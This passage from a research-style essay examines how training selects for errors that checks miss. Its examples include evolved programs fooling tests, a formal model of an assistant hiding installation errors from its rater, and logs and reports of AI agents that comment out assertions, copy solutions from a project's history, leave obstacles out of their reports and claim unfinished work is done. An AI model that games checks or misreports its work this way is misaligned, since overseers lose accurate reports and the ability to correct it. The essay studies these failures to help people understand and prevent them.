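Gupta and Joshi also conclude from the studies they reviewed that the harm depends mainly on whether the policy can find an error in the check and reproduce it, and less on how often the check errs. In one study they cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, and a model still reached 72 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 percent without the reversals. The evidence is narrow, though, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a model from a single family, Alibaba's Qwen.

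All this suggests that reward hacking is not inevitable, contrary to Wang, Tian and colleagues' survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which calls it "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". The survey argues that any practical check gives the same score to very different outputs, such as a valid proof and a made-up one, and that training pushes the policy towards whichever is easier to produce. That explains the danger well, but when the two proofs score the same, training will favour the made-up one only if it is easier to produce reliably and the policy comes across it during training.

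### What a clean test result proves

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing that a program has no bugs (quoted in Harold, 2005, *What You Can't Find*). Testing can still put an upper limit on how often a program fails.

If a program fails on a fraction p of inputs, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−pn) when p is small. When p is 3/n, this is exp(−3), or about 5 percent, and it is lower for higher failure rates. After n tests without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 tests, that is 1 percent.

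Small samples provide much weaker evidence. In one of Zhang's examples, four sampled programs for a task passed the original tests and none of them failed the extra ones. On a slightly stricter version of the same calculation, as many as 60 percent of the programs that pass could still be wrong.

The rule depends on three assumptions. The test inputs must be a random sample of the inputs the program will meet in use. Each test must detect a failure when one occurs. The program must be finalised before the test inputs are drawn, so that the results cannot influence which program is being judged.

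Searching for a program that passes the tests violates the last assumption. Suppose a search generates 5,000 versions of a program, each of which fails on a different random fifth of all inputs. The chance that any one version passes 30 tests is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.12 percent, so about six of the 5,000 will pass them all by luck. If the search keeps one of these, the rule would put its failure rate below 10 percent, but the true rate is 20 percent. The rule relies on a perfect record being unlikely for a program that fails often, but a search that keeps only perfect records makes one expected.

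Fresh tests solve this particular problem. If the developers draw 30 new inputs after the search has finished, a version that fails on a fifth of inputs has a 0.12 percent chance of passing them all.

Testing on new inputs doesn't help when training has selected for errors that the check misses. Suppose a policy has learned to produce failures that the check always accepts. If developers use the same check to judge its outputs on 300 new tasks, all 300 will pass. The developers may correctly conclude that the check will flag fewer than 1 percent of future outputs, yet every one of those outputs may be wrong. Testing relies on the check recognising failures, which it doesn't do here. The developers need a different check, preferably one that had no part in training.

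The rule doesn't limit the hidden errors in an ordinary program either, but a clean record still provides indirect evidence about them, because a bug usually causes some failures that the tests catch and some that they miss. The example of the 100 outputs had four visible failures for every hidden one. If a program written without regard to the tests shows no visible failures in 300 runs, it probably has few hidden ones. Training can remove the visible failures while the hidden ones multiply, and a clean record then no longer provides this evidence.

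### Programs bred to pass tests

Automated program repair, in which one program fixes the bugs in another, resembles both debugging and training. GenProg, one of the first such systems, makes random changes to a faulty program, runs a set of tests on each variant, and breeds the next generation from the variants that pass the most tests. The retrospective *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes GenProg as proof that useful patches could be generated automatically.

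Patches that passed the tests often did not fix the bug. Other researchers later re-examined GenProg's results on 105 bugs and found patches that really passed the tests for 18 of them, but correct patches for only two. A much simpler tool that could only remove functionality did slightly better, producing patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs and correct patches for three.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories of this kind. In one, GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. The "repaired" program always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as in order. In another project, the researchers limited how much processor time a program could use. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses no processor time.

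A story from the biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria shows that a check can have this effect even if it gives no rewards. Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with occasional random changes. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so made more copies. For one experiment, he wanted to stop evolution from increasing the copying rate. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

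Copying rates held steady for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test but copied themselves quickly everywhere else.

Ofria changed the test inputs to match the random ones in the normal environment, but copying rates still went up. Some organisms now performed the useful tasks at random, so one that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of looking slow during its test. He eventually tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removed any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

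Ofria's test was only a filter, like the one that removed 40 of the 100 outputs. The organisms multiplied by copying themselves. Those that passed the test but replicated quickly outside it left more descendants, and further mutations could make those descendants better at doing both. A filter becomes selection when whatever passes is copied with variations and the copies face the filter again.

More testing would have helped against one of the tricks but not the other. An organism that performs the tasks half the time has only about a 3 percent chance of looking slow in five separate tests. But one that always stops on the test inputs will pass any number of tests that use them.

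Lehman and colleagues also describe a program repair experiment that scored each program by how closely its output matched the ideal output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores. One program had deleted the files when it ran, so the scoring code had nothing to compare against and gave full marks to that program and all the others.

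The first deletion was an accident caused by a random change to the code, just as a slip caused the deletion at GitLab. If the researchers had restored the files before each test, only the deleting program would have received the perfect score. It would have left more offspring, and after some generations most of the programs might have deleted the files. Selection would have produced those later deletions, since they would have happened only because earlier ones had scored well.

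The missing files raised every program's score equally, so deleting them gave the program no advantage over its rivals in that round. In the growth formula, q and s were both 1. A missing file looks the same whether the deletion arose by accident or through selection. To tell which, we need to know how the program that deleted it came about and whether deleting files had helped its ancestors pass.

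## A worked model of an assistant that learns to hide error messages

The growth formula takes two pass rates as given, s for honest attempts and q for disguised failures. When a person checks the work by reading a log, those rates depend on what the person believes actually happened. Lang and colleagues modelled that belief mathematically and worked out which behaviour training would favour. Their main example is the assistant that installs software and learns to discard error messages.

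### What happened and what the rater believes

In this model, a run is everything that happens on the computer during one task, and the log is the part of the run that the rater reads. The assistant has access to the full state of the machine, but the rater sees only the log, and different runs can produce the same log.

Each run has a true return G, the total value of everything that happened in it by the rater's own standards. The rater cannot work out G from the log alone, so the model gives the rater a belief B, which assigns a probability to every run that could have left a given log. The apparent return G_obs is the average of G over those runs, weighted by the belief:

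```
G_obs(run) = sum over all runs x of  B(x, given the log of this run) × G(x)
```

Two runs with the same log always have the same apparent return, however much their true returns differ.

During training, the rater compares two logs at a time and picks one. The model assumes that the rater usually picks the log with the higher apparent return, and does so more reliably when the gap is large:

```
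chance of picking the first = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap in G_obs))
```

The number β sets how consistent the rater is. The formula can also be used to infer the gap from the rater's choices. If β is 1 and a rater picks the first log 73 percent of the time, the gap must be 1. With enough comparisons, a training program can calculate the apparent return of every run, up to a constant shared by all runs. Standard methods treat these values as the true returns, on the assumption that the rater saw everything.

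For a policy, J is the average true return over the runs it produces, and J_obs is the average apparent return. The developers want a high J, but training pushes up J_obs. Two further quantities measure how far the rater is off about a run:

```
overestimation error   E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
underestimation error  E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)
```

A policy's overestimation and underestimation errors are the averages of these over its runs.

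### Installing, skipping or hiding

The assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. The driver installation always works and leaves a confirmation in the log. For CUDA, the assistant has three options:

- It can skip the installation, which leaves nothing further in the log.
- It can install CUDA normally, which leaves either a confirmation or an error message.
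- It can add `2>/dev/null` to the command. This discards error messages but keeps ordinary output, so a success still leaves a confirmation and a failure leaves nothing.

The driver is worth 1 point and working CUDA is worth 10. A failed attempt loses 5 points because it may break something else on the computer, as Emmons told Filan. A failed attempt that also discards the error loses 5 + r points, where r is how much the rater minds the concealment itself. Skipping CUDA loses nothing.

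Now suppose the log confirms the driver and doesn't mention CUDA. Either the assistant skipped CUDA, for a return of 1, or it failed and discarded the error, for a return of 1 − 5 − r. Let h be the rater's suspicion, the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure. The apparent return of this log is then

```
(1 − h) × 1 + h × (1 − 5 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)
```

A visible failure leaves the rater nothing to guess, and its return is 1 − 5 = −4. Installing normally and installing with errors discarded look different only when the installation fails, so discarding errors earns the better rating when

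```
1 − h(5 + r) > −4,   which means   h < 5/(5 + r)
```

If r is 1, hiding a failure earns a higher rating than showing it until the rater's suspicion reaches 83 percent. A rater who thinks that four out of five such logs conceal a failure still values them at −3.8, slightly more than an open failure. If r is 0, hiding earns the higher rating at any suspicion short of certainty. The threshold is lower for a rater who objects strongly to concealment, and falls to 20 percent when r is 20.

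The table shows the averages when the installation works half the time, r is 1 and suspicion is 50 percent.

| Policy | True return J | Apparent return J_obs | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Install normally | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Install and discard errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Training favours discarding errors because it appears to be the best option, even though installing normally is better. The loss here is only half a point because r is small. If r were 20 and suspicion were 10 percent, discarding errors would appear to be worth 4.75 but would actually be worth −6.5.

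Lang and colleagues checked the threshold in a small experiment. They gave a learning program a simulated rater's choices on all 28 pairs of the eight possible runs, had it infer a value for each state of the machine, and computed the policy with the highest total value. They kept the installation's chance of success at 50 percent and varied r and h. The policy switched from discarding errors to installing normally exactly where the formula predicts. This confirms the algebra but provides little evidence about people, since the simulated rater was built to follow the model's equations.

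More suspicion doesn't always help. If the installation works less than a third of the time, attempting it does more harm than good on average, and the assistant should skip CUDA. Yet an assistant given standard training never skips it, at any level of suspicion, as long as the installation has some chance of working. Skipping always leaves the ambiguous log, while installing with errors discarded leaves that log only when the installation fails and a confirmation when it works, so installing always looks better.

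Above the threshold, training favours normal installation. Suppose the installation works one time in ten, r is 1 and suspicion is 90 percent. Skipping is worth 1 but looks to the rater like −4.4, because the rater takes it for a cover-up. A normal attempt is worth −2.5 and looks that way to the rater. The assistant therefore learns to attempt an installation that fails nine times in ten, because the rater scores a visible failure higher than silence, even when the silence hides nothing.

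### Looking better and paying for it

Lang and colleagues name two ways such training goes wrong. They define both by comparing a policy with a reference policy, and they use the policy with the highest true return as the reference.

A policy shows deceptive inflation if its overestimation error and apparent return are both higher than the reference policy's. In the table, discarding errors meets both conditions because it raises overestimation error from 0 to 1.5 and apparent return from 3.5 to 4.5.

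A policy shows overjustification if it has both lower underestimation error and lower true return than the reference policy. It corrects an unduly low opinion of its work but performs worse. For example, the nearly hopeless CUDA attempt reduces underestimation from 5.4 to 0 but lowers true return from 1 to −2.5. Emmons compares this to carrying a broom through the living room as a child so that his parents, who were watching television, would see him cleaning. The detour slowed the cleaning and got in the way of the television.

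In a second installation task, an assistant installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. This time a normal installation prints only errors, so a successful one prints nothing. A `--verbose` option prints a long report that the rater would rather not read. A working NumPy adds 5 points, a failed attempt subtracts 1, the unwanted report subtracts 1, and half of all attempts succeed. The best policy is to install NumPy without `--verbose`, which adds 2 points on average.

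A log that doesn't mention NumPy could now mean a quiet success or no attempt. Training favours skipping NumPy if the rater thinks that more than 30 percent of such logs are quiet successes, and favours the verbose installation if the rater thinks that fewer are. At 90 percent, for example, skipping looks to the rater as though it adds 4.5, while the verbose installation adds only 1.5. The results of the corresponding experiment matched the predicted threshold except in four cases, where the assistant chose the verbose installation although the theory predicted skipping.

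Filan objected that overjustification sounds welcome, since people who worry about an AI system want it to keep them informed. Emmons largely agreed. He sees it more as a drawback of caution than as a new danger. He even considers it helpful, because the pressure that rewards hiding failures also rewards showing real successes.

A rater might try to avoid both problems by holding accurate beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that this works if the rater knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly, because J_obs then equals J. But what a log implies changes with the policy. In the table, the rater values every log that doesn't mention CUDA at −2. Once the assistant always discards errors, every such log hides a failure worth −5. If the rater catches on and suspicion rises above 83 percent, discarding errors no longer benefits the assistant, but an assistant that skips CUDA for good reasons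 then looks dishonest too, because a rater who has only the log can't tell the two apart.

### Why one of the two must occur

The central result, Theorem 4.5 in the paper, assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that the same state of the machine always looks the same to the rater, and that training finds a policy with the highest possible apparent return. Suppose this trained policy does not have the highest true return, and some policy with the highest true return does not have the highest apparent return. Then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with that truly best policy.

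The proof starts from the two error measures. For any run, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, because one of the two errors is always zero and the other is the size of the gap. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

```
overestimation − underestimation = J_obs − J
```

The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its right-hand side is larger. Its left-hand side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower J is overjustification.

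In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) define the evaluation error as J_obs − J. They state that a worse policy can look best only if its evaluation error exceeds the best policy's by at least as much as its true return falls short. In the CUDA table, the evaluation error rises by 1.5 and the true return falls by 0.5.

The proof is close to bookkeeping, so the theorem applies widely but gives limited information. Lang and colleagues need to assume deterministic observations only to show that standard training maximises J_obs. The comparison holds for any two policies where one is worse but looks better. Emmons therefore suspects that the same trade-off appears in any process that maximises how good the world looks to people, though he said he would want to check the mathematics. But the theorem doesn't estimate how often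 the policy that looks best is a bad one, or how much is lost.

When the assistant skips NumPy and the rater assumes a quiet success, the policy formally shows overjustification as well as deceptive inflation, even though it has informed nobody of anything. Its underestimation error is zero only because it no longer produces the quiet successes that the rater undervalued.

### Comparing policies and leaving out intent

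A policy's overestimation error alone is a poor test of deception, because a rater with limited information will overestimate some results whatever the assistant does. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which even the truly best action looks better than it is. Comparing the overestimation errors of different policies separates out the error that comes with choosing what looks good over what is good.

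The comparison also needs a sensible baseline. Emmons gave Filan the example of a robot that stands still when it could be reading its owner the names on page 79 of a phone book. The owner would know more if it read them out, but few people would call the motionless robot deceptive. The definition excludes this case by counting only errors about value, and by comparing the robot with one that does its job best instead of one that teaches the most.

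The definition still has odd consequences. Filan pointed out that the same behaviour can count as deceptive with one rater and not with another, because the errors depend on the rater's beliefs. He also noted that the best policy might keep people unusually well informed, in which case a less informative policy would count as deceptive by comparison. Emmons said his group had considered letting users choose the reference policy, but that a poor choice could change the definition's meaning too much.

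Neither condition depends on what the assistant knows or wants. An analyst can apply them using only the policy's runs, their logs, the rater's beliefs and the true values.

The definition also covers hiding things the policy did not cause. In another of the paper's examples, some runs begin in a bad state by chance. The policy can then take a detour that earns extra reward but makes the bad start obvious, or go straight to the end and leave the rater unsure how the run began. If the start was bad enough, training favours going straight to the end, even though the policy gives up real value by skipping the detour.

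### What feedback cannot reveal

Part of the trouble so far is that the training method wrongly assumes the rater has seen everything. If the developers knew exactly what the rater believed, they could build those beliefs into the method instead. In Emmons's simplest illustration, the rater's screen swaps red and blue. A program that accounts for the swap can correctly infer that a rater who seems to prefer blue really prefers red.

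In the CUDA task, even knowing the rater's beliefs perfectly isn't enough to work out what each outcome is worth. A successful installation leaves the same confirmation with or without `2>/dev/null`. If the rater sees the confirmation and thinks both commands are equally likely, a program can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the ratings. Both are actually worth 10, but the ratings would be identical if a normal success were worth 0 and a success with errors discarded were worth 20. If the program chose the second pair of values, it would train the assistant to discard errors, even though its model of the rater was correct.

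Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. If G is the true return, the feedback cannot distinguish it from G + D + c, where c is a constant and D is any pattern of differences that meets two conditions:

- For every log, D averages to zero under the rater's belief, so that it never changes a rating.
- D is the sum of values attached to the individual states in a run, because the model assumes that people value runs in this way.

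In matrix notation, D lies in ker B ∩ im Γ, where B turns the returns of runs into the expected returns of logs and Γ turns the values of states into the returns of runs. The constant is harmless because it raises every policy's expected return equally, but D can change which policy is best.

The second condition sometimes removes the ambiguity entirely, as in the NumPy task. A log that doesn't mention NumPy could come from a quiet success or a skipped installation. We can work out the value of skipping from other logs, which show what Python alone is worth. If the rater values a log that doesn't mention NumPy at 0.5 more than Python alone, and attributes 10 percent of such logs to quiet successes, a working NumPy must be worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

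Lang and colleagues tested both tasks with standard training and with a version that included the simulated rater's beliefs. They set r to 1 and ran each training method ten times, with the same result every time.

| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief about a log with no message | Standard training chose | With beliefs modelled | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Discard errors | Discard errors | Install normally |
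| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Install normally | Skip | Skip |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Skip | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Install verbosely | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Modelling the beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases, and standard training in none. Lang and colleagues attribute the CUDA success to luck, because the ambiguity was still there and the program happened to settle on harmless values. Only the two NumPy cases therefore support the method. Lang and colleagues also describe a case where standard training finds the best action, but a program with an exact model of the beliefs may settle on values that fit all the feedback and lead to a worse action.

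### Noise and blind spots

A rater with an unreliable view is better off than one with a blind spot. In one of the paper's examples, a system can take action a, worth −1, or action b, worth 2. The rater initially considers both equally likely, and the rater's instrument correctly reports which action the system took two times out of three. A report of a then has an apparent value of ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 2 = 0, and a report of b has an apparent value of 1.

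The noise shrinks the gap from 3 to 1. With β at 1, a rater with a clear view would prefer b 95 percent of the time, but through this instrument the figure is only 58 percent. Still, a program that knows the error rate and the rater's beliefs can recover the true gap by solving two equations:

```
⅔a + ⅓b = 0
⅓a + ⅔b = 1
```

The solution is a = −1 and b = 2, up to a constant added to both. The program doesn't need information about which reports the rater received, only more comparisons than it would need with a perfect instrument.

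If the instrument gave the same report for both actions, there would be only one equation, ½a + ½b = ½. Any a and b that add up to 1 would satisfy it, and further comparisons would only confirm the same average.

Recovery from noise requires the rater to update beliefs by Bayes' rule and give every run some chance of occurring. The pattern of reports from one run must also not be a blend of the patterns from others. Lang and colleagues give a counterexample with three runs, in which the third produces reports in proportions exactly halfway between those of the first two. The feedback doesn't determine the values, even though all three patterns differ.

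The ambiguity resembles an unobservable state in Kalman's sense. Some differences in value can't be inferred from the ratings, just as a train's position can't be inferred from its speed readings. But the lack of a position sensor doesn't move the train towards any particular place, whereas the gap in the log changes what the assistant does in the CUDA task. Half of its installations fail whether it installs normally or has been trained with 50 percent suspicion, but the log shows every failure in the first case and none in the second.

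### What the model takes for granted

The installation tasks have a handful of states and a single rater, whose beliefs the researchers wrote down as a table. Real raters don't assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, call the assumption that they do unrealistic and propose that people judge a run by a limited set of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In this model, the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about different observations are varied enough to cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

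Developers would still have to find out what raters believe. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. Filan remarked that the theorem measures the error as the size of a matrix, which is hard to translate into misunderstandings about people. Lang and Forré show that a less exact model of these beliefs can be enough if it can represent everything the true one can. They suggest building it from a large AI model, though their paper is theoretical. Li and colleagues are more sceptical and argue that beliefs specified by hand do not carry over to open-ended tasks, in which an agent writes free text and uses many tools.

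Other assumptions make the model's rater better than a real one. The rater has fixed values, weighs every possibility correctly under the stated beliefs, and makes random errors that the training program can undo exactly. Lang and colleagues expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those in the model. *RLHS* (2025) argues that missing observations are only part of the difficulty, since a rater who sees everything may still be wrong about how an action will turn out.

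By contrast, the assumption that training finds the policy with the highest apparent return may overstate the danger, because training cannot reach that policy if the assistant never happens to try `2>/dev/null`.

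## Evidence that trained models produce errors people and graders miss

The installation assistant exists only as a set of equations and a small simulation. Evidence about real language models comes from test logs, users' experience, developers' own documents and a few training experiments. It bears on three claims, which get harder to establish as the list goes on:

- Some errors are hidden from the check in use.
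- Training made errors more hidden, because the same check misses a larger share of them afterwards.
- Reward for going unnoticed caused the increase, which would not have happened with a check that caught the errors.

Any program with an incomplete test suite has hidden errors, so finding some in a language model doesn't set it apart from ordinary software. Researchers have to compare a model before and after training to show that its hidden errors increased. They also have to train another copy with a better check, and see whether the increase goes away, to show that the original check caused it. The ticket-booking experiment by Williams and colleagues recorded an increase, but a language model simulated the users.

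### Passing scores that hide failures

Automatic scores are the easiest check to study, because the logs show what an agent did to get them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government, tests AI agents on programming and hacking tasks. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) describes how CAISI searched its old logs for passes agents had not earned. AI models read the logs and flagged suspicious ones, then people confirmed each successful case.

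In one programming task, OpenAI's model o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion fail. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program when something that should be true is false. The bug report suggested removing the overlapping values that caused the failure. CAISI found that the model instead turned the assertion into a comment, which the computer ignores. The tests passed, but the overlapping values remained, and the program no longer had the check that detected them.

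In a hacking task, agents had to attack a server through a specific known flaw. The scoring program checked only for the effect, such as a server that no longer responded. GPT-4o kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and got credit for exploiting the flaw even though it hadn't used it.

On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from public software projects, the search found agents gaming the tests in 0.2 percent of logs and copying from later versions of the code in 0.1 percent. On the tasks with known flaws, 4.8 percent of logs contained an unearned pass. These are minimum figures, since the search may have missed cases. At a rate of 0.2 percent, someone who reads 100 logs has only an 18 percent chance of coming across a gamed test, so casual inspection would probably miss the problem.

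CAISI saw many more tricks that failed. Agents guessed at the secret strings that some hacking tasks require. They also rewrote the tests on programming tasks, but the scoring program restores the original tests before it runs. In training, only the tricks that worked would have earned reward, but CAISI was testing finished models. Its logs show that a score can hide a failure. They don't show how the models acquired their tricks, although CAISI's *Background* mentions that the models may have had chances to learn some in training.

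The tests were partly at fault. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the agency had not told agents that they couldn't look up solutions online for one set of hacking tasks, or that they had to use the named flaw in the other set. CAISI therefore counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the purpose of the test, regardless of what the model understood.

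CAISI also cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who made "impossible" versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Honest attempts at an impossible task never pass, so their pass rate in the growth formula is zero, and any trick that ever works would have the advantage in training.

### Failures missing from the report

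Users seldom read an agent's logs. They read its own account of what it did, and that account can leave things out.

In a case from Foretellix, a Claude Fable 5 agent found a finished solution in the project's history, the stored record of changes to the code, and used it without telling the user. If the copied solution works, the code contains no error, but the user wrongly concludes that the agent solved the problem itself. CAISI also caught the older Claude Opus 4 reading later changes in a project's history, though never the solution to its task.

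Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of the same model. Anthropic's report on them, which it calls a system card (Anthropic, 2026), rates the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. It also finds that the model reasons at a significant rate about being graded, and doesn't always put this reasoning into words. In its launch announcement, Anthropic describes the level of misaligned behaviour, including deception, as low. One undisclosed shortcut doesn't contradict that, and it cannot show whether training made such omissions more common.

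Jamie Twiss, chief executive of the analytics firm Carrington Labs, compared nine older and newer versions of ChatGPT in *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse*, a guest article published in IEEE Spectrum in January 2026. He gave them a few lines of Python that used a column missing from the data, and asked them to fix the resulting error and return only the finished code, without commentary. Changing the code can't supply missing data, so the helpful response is to point out that the column isn't there.

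hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026) summarises a result in which GPT-5 filled a new column with each row's number plus one, while older models tended to respond in other ways, such as adding protective checks. GPT-5's code ran without errors, but the values were meaningless. A user who checked only that the program ran would have accepted it.

Twiss's explanation is that companies train coding assistants on whether users accept their suggestions. Inexperienced users accept code that runs, so training would come to favour code that runs over code that reveals a problem. This is plausible, since OpenAI had used thumbs-up data as a reward in 2025, but Twiss offers it as an educated guess and his test doesn't examine it. He gave each model ten attempts at one task, using one prompt. Successive versions of ChatGPT also differ in many ways besides the feedback they learned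 from, and one difference that could matter is how closely they follow instructions. GPT-4 sometimes revealed the missing column by ignoring the request for code only. A model that followed instructions more closely wouldn't do that, although it could still write code that stops with an error.

The models in that test are now out of date, but OpenAI has found something similar in its newest ones. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in two tests these models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a test of this kind under the heading "Blocker Deception". However, the new models scored about the same on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

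This is better evidence than Twiss's that newer models leave more out, because it comes from the developer's own tests of successive models. But it doesn't show which change between the models was responsible. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The models can evidently report an obstacle when told to, so inability is unlikely to explain most of the omissions.

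### Work that looks finished

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has argued more directly that training is the cause. His April 2026 essay, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, draws mostly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He gave them long, difficult tasks and found that they oversold their results, played down problems and often claimed to have finished when they had not.

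Greenblatt describes a case much like that of the installation assistant. He had a model set up some new computers with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the model reported that the task was done. Greenblatt discovered the failure when he tried to use the computers. When he asked the model about it, its response showed that it had detected the errors.

Another time, he asked for a program to run several operations at once using a different method. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. All the existing tests passed, since the code they tested hadn't changed. The model's summary presented the leftover functions as a benefit, because they kept the program compatible with older code.

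Greenblatt suspects that developers reward models for work on tasks that are hard to grade, and that the grading is poor. He infers this from where the failures occur:

- They are most common on difficult tasks that a program can't easily check. Within a task, models tend to skip the parts they are likely to get wrong.
- A model that has left work undone usually says so at once if he asks whether it followed all the instructions. It had the information and didn't volunteer it.
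- Models avoid testing a whole program from end to end and prefer narrow tests that they can be confident of passing. He guesses that failed tests went with low reward in training.

He suspects the models have picked up a collection of habits that did well in training, and he doesn't think they are following a plan. He suggests calling the result "apparent-success-seeking".

Comments on the copy of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* posted to the discussion forum LessWrong briefly state the theory that when graders can't tell real success from apparent success, training favours apparent success because it takes less effort. Like the similar argument by Wang and colleagues, this works only if the lower-effort strategy also passes more often, which is easy to believe on very difficult tasks.

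A commenter who appears to work at an AI company objected that current models don't strategically cover up their mistakes and generally admit them when asked. This is a good argument against scheming, but a weak one against the claim that training selects for errors graders miss. If graders read a report once and ask no questions, training rewards leaving failures out of the report but doesn't reward denying them later. Models also don't always admit mistakes. Another commenter quoted the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, who wrote a paper with Claude's help. He kept asking Claude to look for errors until it found no more, then discovered that it had dropped one source of uncertainty from a plot because the variations seemed too large, and had adjusted the curve to look smoother.

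Other commenters thought the failures reflected ability as much as alignment. Greenblatt agrees that many of his examples mix the two, and that a model may not understand what a task requires. That can't fully explain the case of the computers, where the error messages were plain and the model knew about them. One reader remarked that employees in large organisations also hide mistakes and exaggerate their competence, and that this helps people get hired and promoted. The comparison is therefore more an example of selection than an objection to it.

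The bigger weakness is that Greenblatt's evidence comes from his own experience. His impression is that models are getting better at looking useful faster than at being useful, but he has no measurements of earlier models for comparison. He also runs agents unattended for long periods at the limit of their abilities, which he says probably makes the problems more common than in ordinary use. His account is good evidence that models hide errors from a user who is looking for them, but his explanation of the cause is a hypothesis that fits the pattern.

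In a small experiment, a commenter trained a language model to play a game in which each pair of neighbouring words had to form a common phrase. Another model supplied the reward. The player learned to insist that its phrases were very common even when they weren't. The commenter had built this weakness into the game on purpose, so the result shows that training can produce this habit but not how often ordinary training does.

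Greenblatt used other AI models to review his models' work, and the write-ups sometimes misled these reviewers. Runs in which the agents cheated could look better to a reviewer than runs that made real progress. He also noticed that reviewers seemed to judge a project less accurately if the agents working on it had already been using reviews to decide what to do next. No training took place during these projects, but repeatedly revising the work in response to one reviewer seems to have made it harder for a different reviewer to judge.

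In April he thought it about 70 percent likely that, within a year, these problems would be much smaller on tasks equally hard for the models of that time. In late November Mowshowitz (2026) made a similar complaint about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz found the model very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. This too is one user's judgement.

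### Raters before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared people's judgements of small language models on two tasks, before and after training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model on people's ratings.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a competition-style problem. Raters had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. The raters were 35 readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students with programming experience. They didn't know whether the work came from the model before or after training.

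Collecting the training reward from the raters would have taken too much of their time, so Wen and colleagues used substitutes. For reading, a second language model that imitated human judgements supplied the reward. They tried two such models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, each problem came with an average of 34 tests, and a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest. They chose two because raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

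After training, raters approved more of the models' work, although it was hardly more correct. They also accepted more of the wrong answers. The table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
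| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The increases of "24.1%" and "18.3%" in the study's summary are in percentage points. In relative terms, raters accepted about 60 percent more of the wrong answers in both cases.

The programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors they missed. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but after training, some passed all three to five of the rater's tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3 percent, but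 the rater caught the mistake only in the untrained model's program.

In the reading task, both versions of the model made up evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. The trained version also argued more consistently, while the untrained version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

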